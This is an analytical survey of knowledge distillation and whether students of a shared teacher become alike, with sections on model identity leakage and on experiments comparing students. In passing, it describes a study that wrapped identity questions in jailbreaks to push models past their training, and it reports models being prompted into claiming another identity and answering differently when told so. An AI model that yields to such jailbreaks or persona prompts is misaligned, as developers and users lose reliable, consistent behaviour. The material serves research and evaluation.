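# Does Knowledge Distillation Make AI Models Alike?

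## What distillation is, and what it means for models to be alike

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more capable, and the developer usually wants a student that does nearly as well and costs much less to run. In 2006, Rich Caruana and his team found that a small classifier could learn from the labels a larger one produced and keep much of the larger one's knowledge, according to the trade outlet Techzine. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) note in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that developers of language models now use it at many stages, from initial training on bulk text to later training in reasoning.

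If many student models are trained from one teacher and each picks up its tendencies, then models that different companies sell under different names may give the same answers and make the same mistakes. How far that happens depends on the kind of imitation and on what "alike" means, because the word covers several quantities, and one can increase while another decreases.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

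A classifier computes a probability for each possible answer. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, and repeats. Hinton and his co-authors saw that the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance of its being a carrot. The teacher's full list of probabilities, which they call soft targets, includes this information that the label "BMW" leaves out.

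A confident teacher makes these small probabilities so small that they hardly affect the student's training. The remedy is a setting called temperature. The network computes a raw score z for each answer, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities q:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are about 70%, 21% and 9%, so the ranking of the wrong answers is easy to see. The teacher and student both use the high temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards. Training lowers the cross-entropy, −Σ t_i log s_i, where t_i and s_i are the teacher's and student's probabilities for answer i. For a given teacher, the cross-entropy is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

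In a test on standard images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, with ordinary training, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also learned to match the large one's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the teacher's probabilities for other digits had carried information about what a 3 looks like. A student can therefore resemble its teacher even on inputs of a kind missing from its training examples.

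The original recipe trains the student mainly to match the teacher's soft targets, but also, with less weight, to predict the true label, so it does not aim at a perfect copy. A small student typically cannot match the soft targets exactly, and the researchers found that adding the true label improved results by making the student err towards the right answer.

### Learning from texts

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied distillation to machine translation. Matching the teacher's probabilities word by word worked, but they wanted the student to imitate whole sentences, and there are far too many possible sentences to list. Their shortcut, sequence-level distillation, is to train a teacher, have it translate every sentence in the training set, and train the student on the highest-scoring translations it finds, as if a person had written them. Supervised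 fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a model on example prompts and answers. For a present-day language model, sequence-level distillation amounts to SFT with answers written by the teacher.

The student in this procedure receives only text, never probabilities, and that text shows only a small part of the teacher's behaviour. Between German and English, the single translation that Kim and Rush's simplest search found had on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. A student that learned perfectly from such data would always give the teacher's top answer. The developer can instead draw the teacher's answers at random, in proportion to their probability. Averaged over many draws, the training loss then equals the cross-entropy against the teacher's whole distribution, so enough sampled text trains the student towards the same result as the probabilities would.

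A student trained only to continue its teacher's sentences is prone to compounding errors in use, when it must continue its own. An early mistake produces text unlike anything in its training data, which leads to more mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it token by token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, tested it with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, it improved on the starting student by 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic reasoning. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite evidence that a capable teacher can mislead the student after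 the student makes a mistake, because the teacher then has to continue a text it would not have written.

Zucchet and Linderman put these variants into one formula. For each prompt, either the teacher or the student writes a text, and at each token the training procedure measures the mismatch between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. A developer can choose the writer and the measure of mismatch separately, and the measure has its own effect on how varied the student's answers become. When the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, the common measures all have the same best solution, which is the teacher itself. A smaller model normally cannot do this, and the best solution then differs from one measure to another.

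### What a paying customer can do

Many of the strongest teachers are commercial products that outsiders pay to use, sending prompts and receiving text. That access is enough for sequence-level distillation, in which the customer collects answers and fine-tunes a student on them. This can happen on a very large scale, whether or not the provider's terms allow it. Techzine reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has accused its competitor Alibaba of drawing 28.8 million conversations from Claude through 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

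A customer can train a model to match another model's probabilities only to the extent that the provider returns them. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) described a setting that returned the probability of each token in the answer and of up to five likely alternatives at each position, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. The company's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists the setting, but support varies by model and is largely gone for the newest ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they have switched off the model's reasoning. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest released model, so its customers get only text.

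On-policy distillation requires still more, because the teacher must supply probabilities for tokens that the student chose, and OpenAI's setting covers only the tokens that the teacher writes. Another obstacle arises when the two models split text into tokens differently, because their probabilities then refer to different units. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation through such interfaces, therefore treats ordinary on-policy methods as unusable there.

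Researchers have built substitutes. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers the discriminator scored highly. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines the wider family as methods in which the student writes answers and learns from feedback grounded in the teacher's texts, without the teacher's probabilities or weights. In the methods that Song and Zheng survey, the feedback is a reward for the whole response, which is much coarser than a correction at every token.

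Outsiders also see less text than they used to, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer fully disclose the reasoning steps that precede an answer, according to Techzine. A company that distils its own large model into a smaller one has none of these restrictions. So if students of one teacher do grow alike, models from different companies should become alike mainly through written answers, while one company's models may become alike through every channel.

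### Closeness to the teacher, diversity and likeness

Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's. It is easy to confuse with accuracy, but high accuracy in a student is weak evidence of fidelity, because two models can reach the same score while failing on different inputs and assigning different probabilities. For this reason, *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) rejects the inference from equal scores to fidelity, which it calls the "retention assumption". It cites a study of distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% between student and teacher, which accuracy scores missed.

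Within-model diversity is how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary. Zucchet and Linderman measure it with entropy, which is zero when the model always makes the same choice and rises as the probability spreads out across choices. Agarwal and colleagues use Self-BLEU, which scores word overlap among a model's answers from 0 (maximum diversity) to 100 (the same text every time).

Between-model likeness is how similar different models' answers to the same prompt are, and neither of the other two quantities determines it. If one model always names blue as its favourite colour and another always names green, neither has any diversity, yet their answers never match. If two models both choose evenly among the same hundred colours, their probabilities are identical, but a user who asks each of them once will get the same colour only 1% of the time.

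A simple way to put a number on likeness is the match probability, the chance that one answer drawn from each of two models is the same answer. If the first model gives answer i with probability p_i and the second with probability q_i, then

match probability = Σ_i p_i × q_i

Suppose one model gives three possible answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives the same answers with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Their answers match with probability 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.10, or 29%. If both copy the first model, the probability of a match rises to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%. The increase comes entirely from the two models now having the same probability for each answer. Each model's own answers are as varied as before, since the original models had the same three probabilities in a different order.

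It can also come from narrowing. A little algebra rewrites the formula as

Σ p_i q_i = ½ (Σ p_i² + Σ q_i²) − ½ Σ (p_i − q_i)²

The first part is the average chance that each model matches itself when asked the same question twice. It rises as a model's answers become less varied. The second part is a penalty for the distance between the models. In the example, the self-match is 0.38 and the penalty is 0.09. Sharpening both copies to (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) makes them match 66.5% of the time, although they are no closer than two identical models already were. The two parts call for different remedies, but a higher match rate alone doesn't show which part has changed.

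### Likeness compared with what?

Any two competent models will nearly always agree on the capital of France, even without a shared teacher. Homogenisation therefore means an increase in likeness between models above what it would have been without the shared teacher. In the worked example, the increase is 9 percentage points (38% rather than 29%), assuming the second model would otherwise have answered with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

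No one can observe how the same models would have turned out without a shared teacher, so an experimenter has to build a comparison. The natural design starts with copies of a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. The experimenter trains some copies on answers from one common teacher and others on answers from separate teachers or from people, using the same prompts for all of them. The choice of comparison affects the result. If two developers would otherwise have used different strong teachers that already resembled each other, sharing a teacher adds little similarity.

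Distillation can even make models less alike by this measure. Two models that both answer with probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0) give the same answer 82% of the time. If both copy a teacher that answers with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), they give the same answer 38% of the time. Any shared teacher whose answers are more varied than its students' were would have this effect, so experiments are needed to find out whether distillation makes models more alike.

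### Agreement beyond chance

When questions have right answers, good models agree simply because they are good. Take two models that are each 90% accurate on yes/no questions and whose errors are unrelated. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Chance-corrected agreement removes this baseline:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

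The expected agreement is calculated from the two accuracies alone. A result of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means they agree on every question. Suppose the two models agree on 91% of questions. The corrected figure is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. They disagree on the other 9%, and since their accuracies are equal, each is wrong on half of those, or 4.5% of all questions. Each model is wrong on 10% of questions overall, so both are wrong on the remaining 5.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1%, so a nine-point increase in agreement makes joint errors more than five times as common.

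The baseline is flawed because it treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model is 80% accurate on the hard half, with errors that are otherwise unrelated. Each is still 90% accurate overall, but they now agree on 84% of questions and are both wrong on 2%, and the corrected figure is 0.11 instead of 0. Two models will show some excess agreement if the same questions are hard for both, even if they have nothing else in common, so a positive figure does not by itself indicate a common teacher.

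Essays and advice rarely match word for word, so researchers need a looser measure for open-ended answers, such as embedding similarity. A separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content get similar lists, and the researcher computes how close two lists are. This measure captures shared topic and phrasing well, but it captures a text's argument less well, so two essays on the same subject can score as similar even if they reach opposite conclusions.

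The other common measure is a language model acting as judge, which can assess either whether two answers have the same meaning or how good an answer is, depending on the question it is given. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o judge quality by writing reference answers and scoring each student's answers against them. One student, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 52.1 on the main test set after training with the discriminator, while its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. These scores must measure quality, because a measure of fidelity could not put a student above its teacher. The version of that student trained by plain sequence-level distillation shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the discriminator-trained version did, but the judge gave it a lower score. Which student is closer to the teacher therefore depends on the measure.

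### The claim in five premises

With these definitions the worry about shared teachers can be written as an argument:

1. Distillation moves students toward their teacher.
2. Two students of one teacher thereby move toward each other.
3. Many models in use share teachers.
4. The likeness seen among models is not due to other causes.
5. The likeness does harm.

The training objective makes the first premise plausible. It is still an open question how far a student moves, and whether the movement extends beyond the training prompts to traits that nobody meant to transfer.

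The step to the second premise is partly simple geometry. If the distance between two models is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, two students that are each within 0.1 of the teacher are within 0.2 of each other. This guarantee is useful if the students started far apart and both ended up close to the teacher, but students that move only part of the way can end up further apart than they started. Suppose two identical students answer yes 20% of the time, and their teacher answers yes 80% of the time. If long training takes one student to 70% and brief training takes the other to 30%, both have moved toward the teacher, but they are now 40 percentage points apart. Students of different sizes, or with different amounts of training, could separate in this way.

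The third premise is about what developers have done, so no laboratory result can establish it. The direct evidence is a model's lineage, the record of which weights and teachers it descends from. If a developer doesn't publish that record, outsiders have to infer the lineage from the model's behaviour, including the text it produces about its own origin.

An argument from observed likeness is most open to doubt at its fourth premise. Language models learn from much the same public text and, as the example of easy and hard questions showed, they can make the same errors without sharing a teacher. Finding that today's models are alike is therefore compatible with distillation having a large effect or none. Telling these two possibilities apart requires a comparison that varies the teacher and keeps everything else the same.

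Whether similarity between models is harmful depends on what they have in common. If two assistants both give the correct dose of a medicine, that similarity is desirable. The concern is the 5.5% of questions that both get wrong, because someone who consults the second model to check the first will get the same error again.

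## Models that claim to be other models

Asking a model who made it is the easiest way to get a clue about its lineage, but the answer is often wrong. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has called itself ChatGPT. Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, has replied to "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey from March 2026, put 56 short queries in English and Chinese to each of 102 models. More than a third of the models named a different model at least once. Kimi K2.5 did so 39% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 16%.

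Identity leakage occurs when a model claims to be another developer's model or to have been made by another developer. Distillation is the obvious suspected cause, since a student trained on Claude's answers might also learn to call itself Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude. If false names were reliable evidence of a model's teacher, outsiders could find out which models share a teacher by asking each model its name.

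### Two tests for distillation

Lee, Zhou and colleagues extended the concern about homogenisation to language models in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), using two tests that need only a model's answers. The models they tested are now out of date, but later work has built on the method.

The identity test tries to draw out a false name under pressure. Lee and colleagues wrote 25 questions about a model's developer, partners, location and technology, and doubled the set with translations. An automated tool embedded the questions in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model set aside its training, and kept varying the versions that worked. The researchers ran this on eight models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of the answers. Each score is the share of attempts that produced a false identity, under one of three definitions:

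- The loose score counts any contradiction of the facts about the model, such as the wrong country for its developer.
- The strict score counts only claims to be ChatGPT or Claude, or to come from OpenAI or Anthropic.
- The hard score also requires that the prompt contain no identity-related keyword, so that the model can't simply be repeating a name it was given.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.34, 0.25 and 0.07. The fall from 0.25 to 0.07 suggests that the prompt had supplied a hint in most of the successful attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious answers. The researchers checked samples by hand for four of the models and agreed with 96% to 100% of the strict positives, so the judge was identifying the claims correctly. However, the strict score covers only two developers, so a model distilled from Gemini that called itself Gemini would score zero.

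For the similarity test, Lee and colleagues gave twelve models the same questions, drawn from a set of difficult user requests, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. A language model then rated how closely each answer resembled GPT-4o's in style, logical structure and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 3.628, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.740, DeepSeek-V3 4.102 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.174. An earlier version of GPT-4o averaged 4.240, only slightly higher than Qwen-Max.

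The researchers concluded from the two tests together that most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as the exceptions, and that base models show more of it than the assistants developers make from them. Comparing the two tests' results makes both conclusions harder to accept.

| Model | Strict identity score, base model | Strict identity score, finished assistant | Similarity to GPT-4o, finished assistant |
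|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.288 | 0.082 | 3.628 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.208 | 0.001 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.211 | 0.000 | 4.141 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | 0.25 | 4.102 |
| Qwen-Max | not tested | 0.25 | 4.174 |

The finished Qwen2.5-72B never gave a false name, while DeepSeek-V3 gave one in a quarter of attempts, yet Qwen's answers were slightly closer to GPT-4o's. Llama has the highest identity score of any base model but the lowest similarity score of any assistant. The two tests rank the models differently, so at least one of them is a poor measure of how much a model learned from GPT.

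### Base models have no identity to contradict

When a base model is given a conversation in which someone asks an AI who built it, the model continues with a likely answer, which on the public web is often OpenAI. According to *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, an experiment from July 2026, the pretraining text of the open model OLMo-3 contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and only 65,831 of DeepSeek. A base model that names OpenAI is therefore reproducing a common pattern in its data, and it hasn't yet acquired an identity that this answer could contradict.

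Lee and colleagues acknowledge that public web data probably includes other models' outputs. Learning from such text could loosely be called distillation, but nobody chose those models as teachers, and every developer who trains on the web gets much the same exposure. The base-model scores therefore can't distinguish a company that deliberately collected ChatGPT's answers from one that only downloaded web pages.

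The score falls between base and finished models because developers train their assistants to give the right name. That training can lower the strict score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.208 to 0.001 without changing how the model writes an essay or solves an equation. Lee and colleagues observed only what the models called themselves, yet they read the fall as a sign that fine-tuning can reduce homogenisation.

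The two Llama figures may differ because Llama's pretraining text was full of chatbot transcripts while its later training drew on other material. If so, a base model's identity score is a poor guide to the answers of the assistant that people use.

### A known student of GPT

Microsoft's Phi-4 can be used to check both tests, because Microsoft documents that it trained the model on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. Lee and colleagues describe Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT. A test that reliably detects models distilled from GPT should therefore rank it near the top.

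Microsoft's model did not have the highest score in the identity test. Most of its answers named Microsoft, or a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI, and the judge accepted both. The researchers infer that Microsoft deliberately curated its training data on identity. So a developer that openly uses a teacher can pass the test by curating this data, and a developer that hides its teacher has more reason to do so.

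Phi-4's similarity score was 4.045, below those of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max, whose use of GPT the test was supposed to uncover. Lee and colleagues got a better result from a cruder measure, which counted the two-word sequences that each model's answers shared with GPT-4o's. Phi-4 scored 0.277, higher than any other model, including the earlier GPT-4o at 0.269. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.220, close to Llama's 0.213. The researchers take the difference in ranking as evidence that their judge captures logic as well as wording. It could just as well mean that wording is the better sign of a teacher, though one known student is too few to tell.

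### What raises the similarity score

To validate the similarity test, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the evaluation data itself. Its score on the difficult user requests rose from 3.554 after one pass through the data to 4.222 after three. This confirms that the score responds when a model moves closer to answers it has trained on. But a detector must also give high scores to students on questions they haven't trained on, and low scores to capable models that weren't distilled from the teacher.

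The paper contains a better check, though it uses it for another purpose. DeepSeek made a family of smaller models by distilling its reasoning model, R1, into existing Qwen and Llama models, so their teacher is known. On the mathematics problems, the student built on Llama-70B scored 3.783 for similarity to R1 and, in a separate comparison, 3.757 for similarity to OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. The student built on Qwen-32B scored 3.770 against R1 and 3.653 against o1-preview. These figures alone give little basis for identifying the real teacher. R1's solutions resemble o1-preview's very closely, with a score of 4.679, which may be why its students resemble both.

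Lee and colleagues also found that larger students resembled R1 more. Among students built on Qwen, the similarity score rose from 3.249 at 1.5 billion parameters to 3.770 at 32 billion. The researchers infer that larger models learn more of the teacher's patterns. But larger models also solve more problems correctly, and correct solutions tend to look alike whoever wrote them. Unlike chance-corrected agreement, the similarity score does not adjust for this.

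Averaged over the three sets of questions, DeepSeek-V3 was 0.36 points closer to GPT-4o than Claude was. In its main conclusion, the paper treats DeepSeek-V3 as a student model but not Claude. On the mathematics problems alone, however, the two scored 4.130 and 4.114, a gap of less than 0.02. Nearly all of the difference comes from questions that give models more freedom in what to include and how to present it. That could be because DeepSeek learned GPT's manner of answering, or because DeepSeek and OpenAI made similar choices about how an assistant should write.

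### Newer models and changing rates

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, August 2026) tested 16 newer models with a different procedure. It used 12 prompts written by hand, three of which included images, and ran each in ten separate conversations. The prompts asked about identity indirectly, such as through a story or a puzzle. One model put the question, a second asked for up to three follow-ups if the reply was evasive, and a third judged the whole conversation. The strict rate is the share of conversations in which the tested model directly stated a false identity. The lenient rate also includes false identities that the model hedged or gave as part of a role.

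Strict rates ranged from 0 to 82%. MiniMax-M2.5 was highest, with a lenient rate of 96%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus at 74% and Step-3.5-Flash at 66%. Grok-4.1-fast and GPT-5.4-Nano were at or near zero. Models that claimed another company's identity most often named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

How often a model gives a false identity varies greatly between prompts. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5 never gave one on seven of the twelve prompts, but did so in 70% to 100% of conversations on the other five. Its overall rate could therefore have been close to zero or close to 100% with a different set of prompts. Kimi K3's answers also depended on the wording. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, an experiment from July 2026, describes separate probes by Ryan Greenblatt in which most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one phrasing.

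Rates also fell sharply between versions, from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in Kimi K2.6. Krishna and Jain suggest that the newer versions had stronger training in their own identity, though they say this needs confirmation. If the rate instead measured how much a model had learned from other companies' models, both companies would have had to remove most of that influence in a single release.

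The change in K3's answers supports their suggestion. In the persona experiment, the researchers asked K3 who it was ten times on 17 July 2026, and it claimed to be Claude four times. On 20 July it gave its own name all ten times. Three days is far too short to retrain a large model without a teacher's text, and the researchers suspect that Moonshot made a change on its servers. On 20 July, K3 presumably still retained anything it had learned from Claude.

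Krishna and Jain call their evidence correlative. They didn't collect human labels for the verdicts, and when they checked a subset by hand, they found that the judge did not consistently separate direct false claims from indirect ones. That weakens the strict rates in particular, because they depend on the distinction. The role-play prompts are another problem, since a model that invents an origin for a character may simply be following the instructions.

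### False names with other causes

Some false claims are very unlikely to come from a teacher. The March 2026 survey found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified itself correctly in English, but in Chinese it claimed to be ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. Google's Gemini-Pro once claimed, also in Chinese, to be Baidu's Wenxin. Few people would conclude that Anthropic trained Claude on DeepSeek's outputs, or that Google trained Gemini on Baidu's. *Who do LLMs self identify as* offers a simpler explanation. Just after ChatGPT's release, nearly any model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it, because ChatGPT was the main example of an assistant in the training text. As that text came to describe more assistants, the name a model was most likely to give began to depend on context, and in Chinese it is often DeepSeek.

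A model can also claim to be another model because the question implies that it is. In tests for *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models which version of another company's model they were. It was fairly easy to get GPT-4o, when used through OpenAI's API, to say it was Claude. Gemini 2.0 Flash typically agreed that it was Claude and that Anthropic had trained it.

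An older study, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), put 77 identity questions to 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. It then compared the models' word distributions in answers to a shared set of questions. Versions of the same model had similar distributions, while the models that had misidentified themselves had clearly different ones. The researchers concluded that the false claims came from hallucination, the generation of plausible but untrue text, and that no model had copied another.

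Their method provides good evidence against rebranding, in which a company sells another company's model under its own name. Users had suspected this of Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, after its output appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek denied the accusation and blamed training data that it had in common with other developers. The method provides much weaker evidence against distillation, because a student usually has its own pretraining before it learns from its teacher's text, so its word patterns can remain distinct even if it learned a lot from the teacher. Hallucination also doesn't explain why the invented name is so often that of a famous competitor. Something in the training text has to make that name likely, and it could come from web pages, a teacher's answers, or both.

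### How much a false name proves

To separate these causes, the July 2026 experiment on self-identification varied only the source of the training answers. The researchers took about a thousand everyday questions with human-written answers, collected answers to the same questions from several commercial models, and removed every item that mentioned AI, a model or a company. They then fine-tuned copies of open models on each set of answers and asked each fine-tuned model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

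Before this training, the base version of OLMo-3-32B claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers. Training on the human answers raised the figure to 45.5%, although no model had written them, and training on GPT-4o's answers raised it to 70.5%. The model claimed to be Claude in 2.8% of its answers after training on the human answers and in 52.8% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4. A teacher can therefore pass on its name through text that never mentions it. The model had apparently learned in pretraining to associate Claude's style of writing with Claude's name. Consistent with this, the effect was stronger in models with more recent pretraining data, and Pythia, the only base model that showed no GPT effect, was also the only one whose own answers did not favour the GPT name.

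These figures allow a rough estimate of what a false name is worth. The odds that a model had a certain teacher, after it has claimed that teacher's name, are

odds after the claim = odds before × (rate of the claim with the teacher / rate without it)

The ratio is 70.5 / 45.5, or about 1.5, for a claim to be GPT, and 52.8 / 2.8, or about 19, for a claim to be Claude. If an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model learned from a given company's models, one claim to be GPT raises that to about 28%, which is hardly worth acting on, while one claim to be Claude raises it to about 83%.

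The second figure is probably too high for any model on the market. It comes from a single training run on one base model, and it treats human-written answers as the only alternative to Claude's. A real developer might have used a public dataset of Claude conversations, or the outputs of another company's model that had learned from Claude. Either would lead the developer's model to give Claude's name, even if the developer never used Claude directly. Repeated answers from the same model add less evidence than they seem to, because they share whatever caused the first. But the contrast between the two ratios should hold more widely. ChatGPT's name is so common in training text that models give it even without distillation, so a rarer name is stronger evidence of distillation.

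The name is also imprecise, because fine-tuned models mostly gave an older, better-known version from their teacher's family rather than the version that had taught them. For example, a large Qwen model that had learned from Claude Sonnet 4 called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

When a model gives its own name correctly, that proves even less about whether it learned from another model. Training OLMo on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5 had little effect on what it called itself, so asking its name would not have revealed the distillation. Some models that had already completed their full assistant training, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, barely changed what they called themselves, whichever teacher was used. The researchers consider answers to direct questions about identity weak evidence of distillation, and are unsure whether even their own method could detect it.

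### The name and the rest of the behaviour

A model can claim to be Claude without answering like Claude, and homogenisation depends on the answers. In the same experiment, a large Qwen model claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. In a small test of 20 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, it still asserted the Chinese government's positions far more often than Claude did. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about the island's status, while Claude hedged each time. The training answers were responses to everyday questions, so they may have contained nothing that would teach a different view of Taiwan.

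Kimi K3 shows a similar split. The persona experiment compared its style with the styles of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in scenarios that tempt a model to lie. Sonnet introduced its honest replies with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" 88% of the time, K3 did so 11% of the time, and GPT-5.2 never did. K3 used long dashes in 95% of its responses and GPT-5.2 in 92%, while Sonnet used none. K3 was about as honest as Claude in these scenarios, but so was GPT-5.2, so honesty can't distinguish between the two possible teachers. The researchers chose the phrases by hand and call this part of the work exploratory.

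GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, did almost the opposite. It gave its own name in all ten trials. When told that it was Claude, it used the honesty phrases more often, up from 12% to 42%, and its share of uncensored answers to sensitive questions about China rose from 17% to 85%. So a model can have learned a good deal about how Claude writes without identifying itself as Claude unprompted. Much of GLM's imitation was exaggerated, though. It wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of its responses as Claude, compared with 1% for the real Sonnet. The increase in uncensored answers wasn't specific to Claude either, since GLM gave them 62% to 81% of the time when told that a Western company had developed it.

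A false name is therefore a reason to examine a model's training, but a poor measure of how closely the model resembles the one it names. Developers are less likely to change a model's ordinary answers, because training it to give the right name gives them no particular reason to change which colour it picks. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word replies to requests such as naming a colour, using the unusual choices that each model tends to repeat. Of the 96 commercial services it examined, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. The paper proposes using the same technique to check whether one company's model derives from another's.

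## Experiments that compare students of the same teacher

Outsiders can usually only infer which teacher a commercial model was distilled from. In an experiment, researchers choose the teacher, train as many students from it as their budget allows, and measure how alike the students become.

### What closeness to the teacher guarantees

The distance between two students is at most the sum of their distances from the teacher. The same limit applies to how often single answers differ, because two students can't answer a question differently unless at least one of them also differs from the teacher:

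disagreement between the students ≤ first student's disagreement with the teacher + second student's disagreement with the teacher

If two students each disagree with their teacher on 10% of questions, they can disagree with each other on at most 20%. That limit rises to 80% if each disagrees with the teacher on 40%, which rules out very little. So the claim that a shared teacher makes students alike depends heavily on how often the students agree with the teacher.

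Two students reach the limit only if they never depart from the teacher on the same question. If each departs on 40% of questions and their departures are unrelated, exactly one departs on 48% of questions and both depart on 16%. They then disagree with each other on 48% to 64% of questions, depending on how often they give the same answer when both depart. If they instead depart on the same questions and give the same answers, they agree completely, even though each follows the teacher only 60% of the time. Two copies of one small model could come close to this, because both will often fail to follow a large teacher on the same questions. Students can therefore be very similar even when their fidelity to the teacher is low, but something other than the teacher must then explain the similarity.

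Homogenisation is harder to guarantee, because it means that students are more alike than they would have been without a common teacher. If models without a common teacher disagree on 25% of questions, each student must disagree with the teacher on less than 12.5% for the limit alone to show that sharing a teacher made them more alike.

### Noise in the teacher's answers

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained large numbers of students from one teacher and measured how much they varied. They began with linear regression, in which a student predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and an exact formula gives the best weights. The teacher's answer to each training input is its true prediction plus random noise with variance σ², and every student learns from its own noisy answers. At a new input x, the variance of the students' predictions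 is

variance between students = σ² × xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where X is the table of training inputs. The second factor depends only on the inputs, so doubling the variance of the noise doubles the variance between students. In the simplest case, each student learns a single number by averaging 100 noisy answers, and the variance between students is σ²/100. If the teacher has no noise, all the students are identical.

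Cui and Pei also prove that a student's expected squared distance from the teacher's noise-free predictions grows in proportion to σ², with the same factor. Two students with separate noise differ from the teacher independently, so the expected squared distance between them is twice the expected squared distance between either student and the teacher. In this simple setting, the students' fidelity to the teacher therefore determines how alike they are.

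The result depends on each student receiving separate noise. If all the students train on the same file of teacher answers, they fit the same noise, and linear regression produces the same student each time. By this reasoning, developers who download the same public dataset of a model's answers should end up with more similar models than developers who each collect their own answers.

To test the theorem, the researchers used 506 records of Boston house prices and varied the noise from zero to twice the variance of the prices. They trained 1,000 students at each noise level. The variance between linear students rose in proportion to the noise, as predicted, while the variance between small neural networks rose faster than that. More noise also made both kinds of student less accurate.

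In another experiment, Cui and Pei gave each student a different random selection of the teacher's answers, this time without noise. Every selection produced exactly the same linear student, because a linear student can represent a linear teacher perfectly and enough noise-free answers of any kind determine the teacher's weights. Neural-network students differed, but less as the selections grew. Developers who ask a teacher different questions can therefore end up with the same student, but this is guaranteed only if the student can reproduce its teacher exactly, which a smaller language model normally can't.

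### Twenty nearly identical language models

For language models, Cui and Pei used GPT-2 as the teacher and DistilGPT2, a smaller version of it, for the students. Both are tiny by current standards. The students learned from GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions, and they were scored by how similar the embeddings of their answers were to those of the teacher's answers.

In one experiment, researchers trained 20 students and sampled 20 responses from each. All the students closely resembled the teacher on average, and the spread of their scores was too small to see on the graph. The researchers conclude that consistent distillation produces consistent students.

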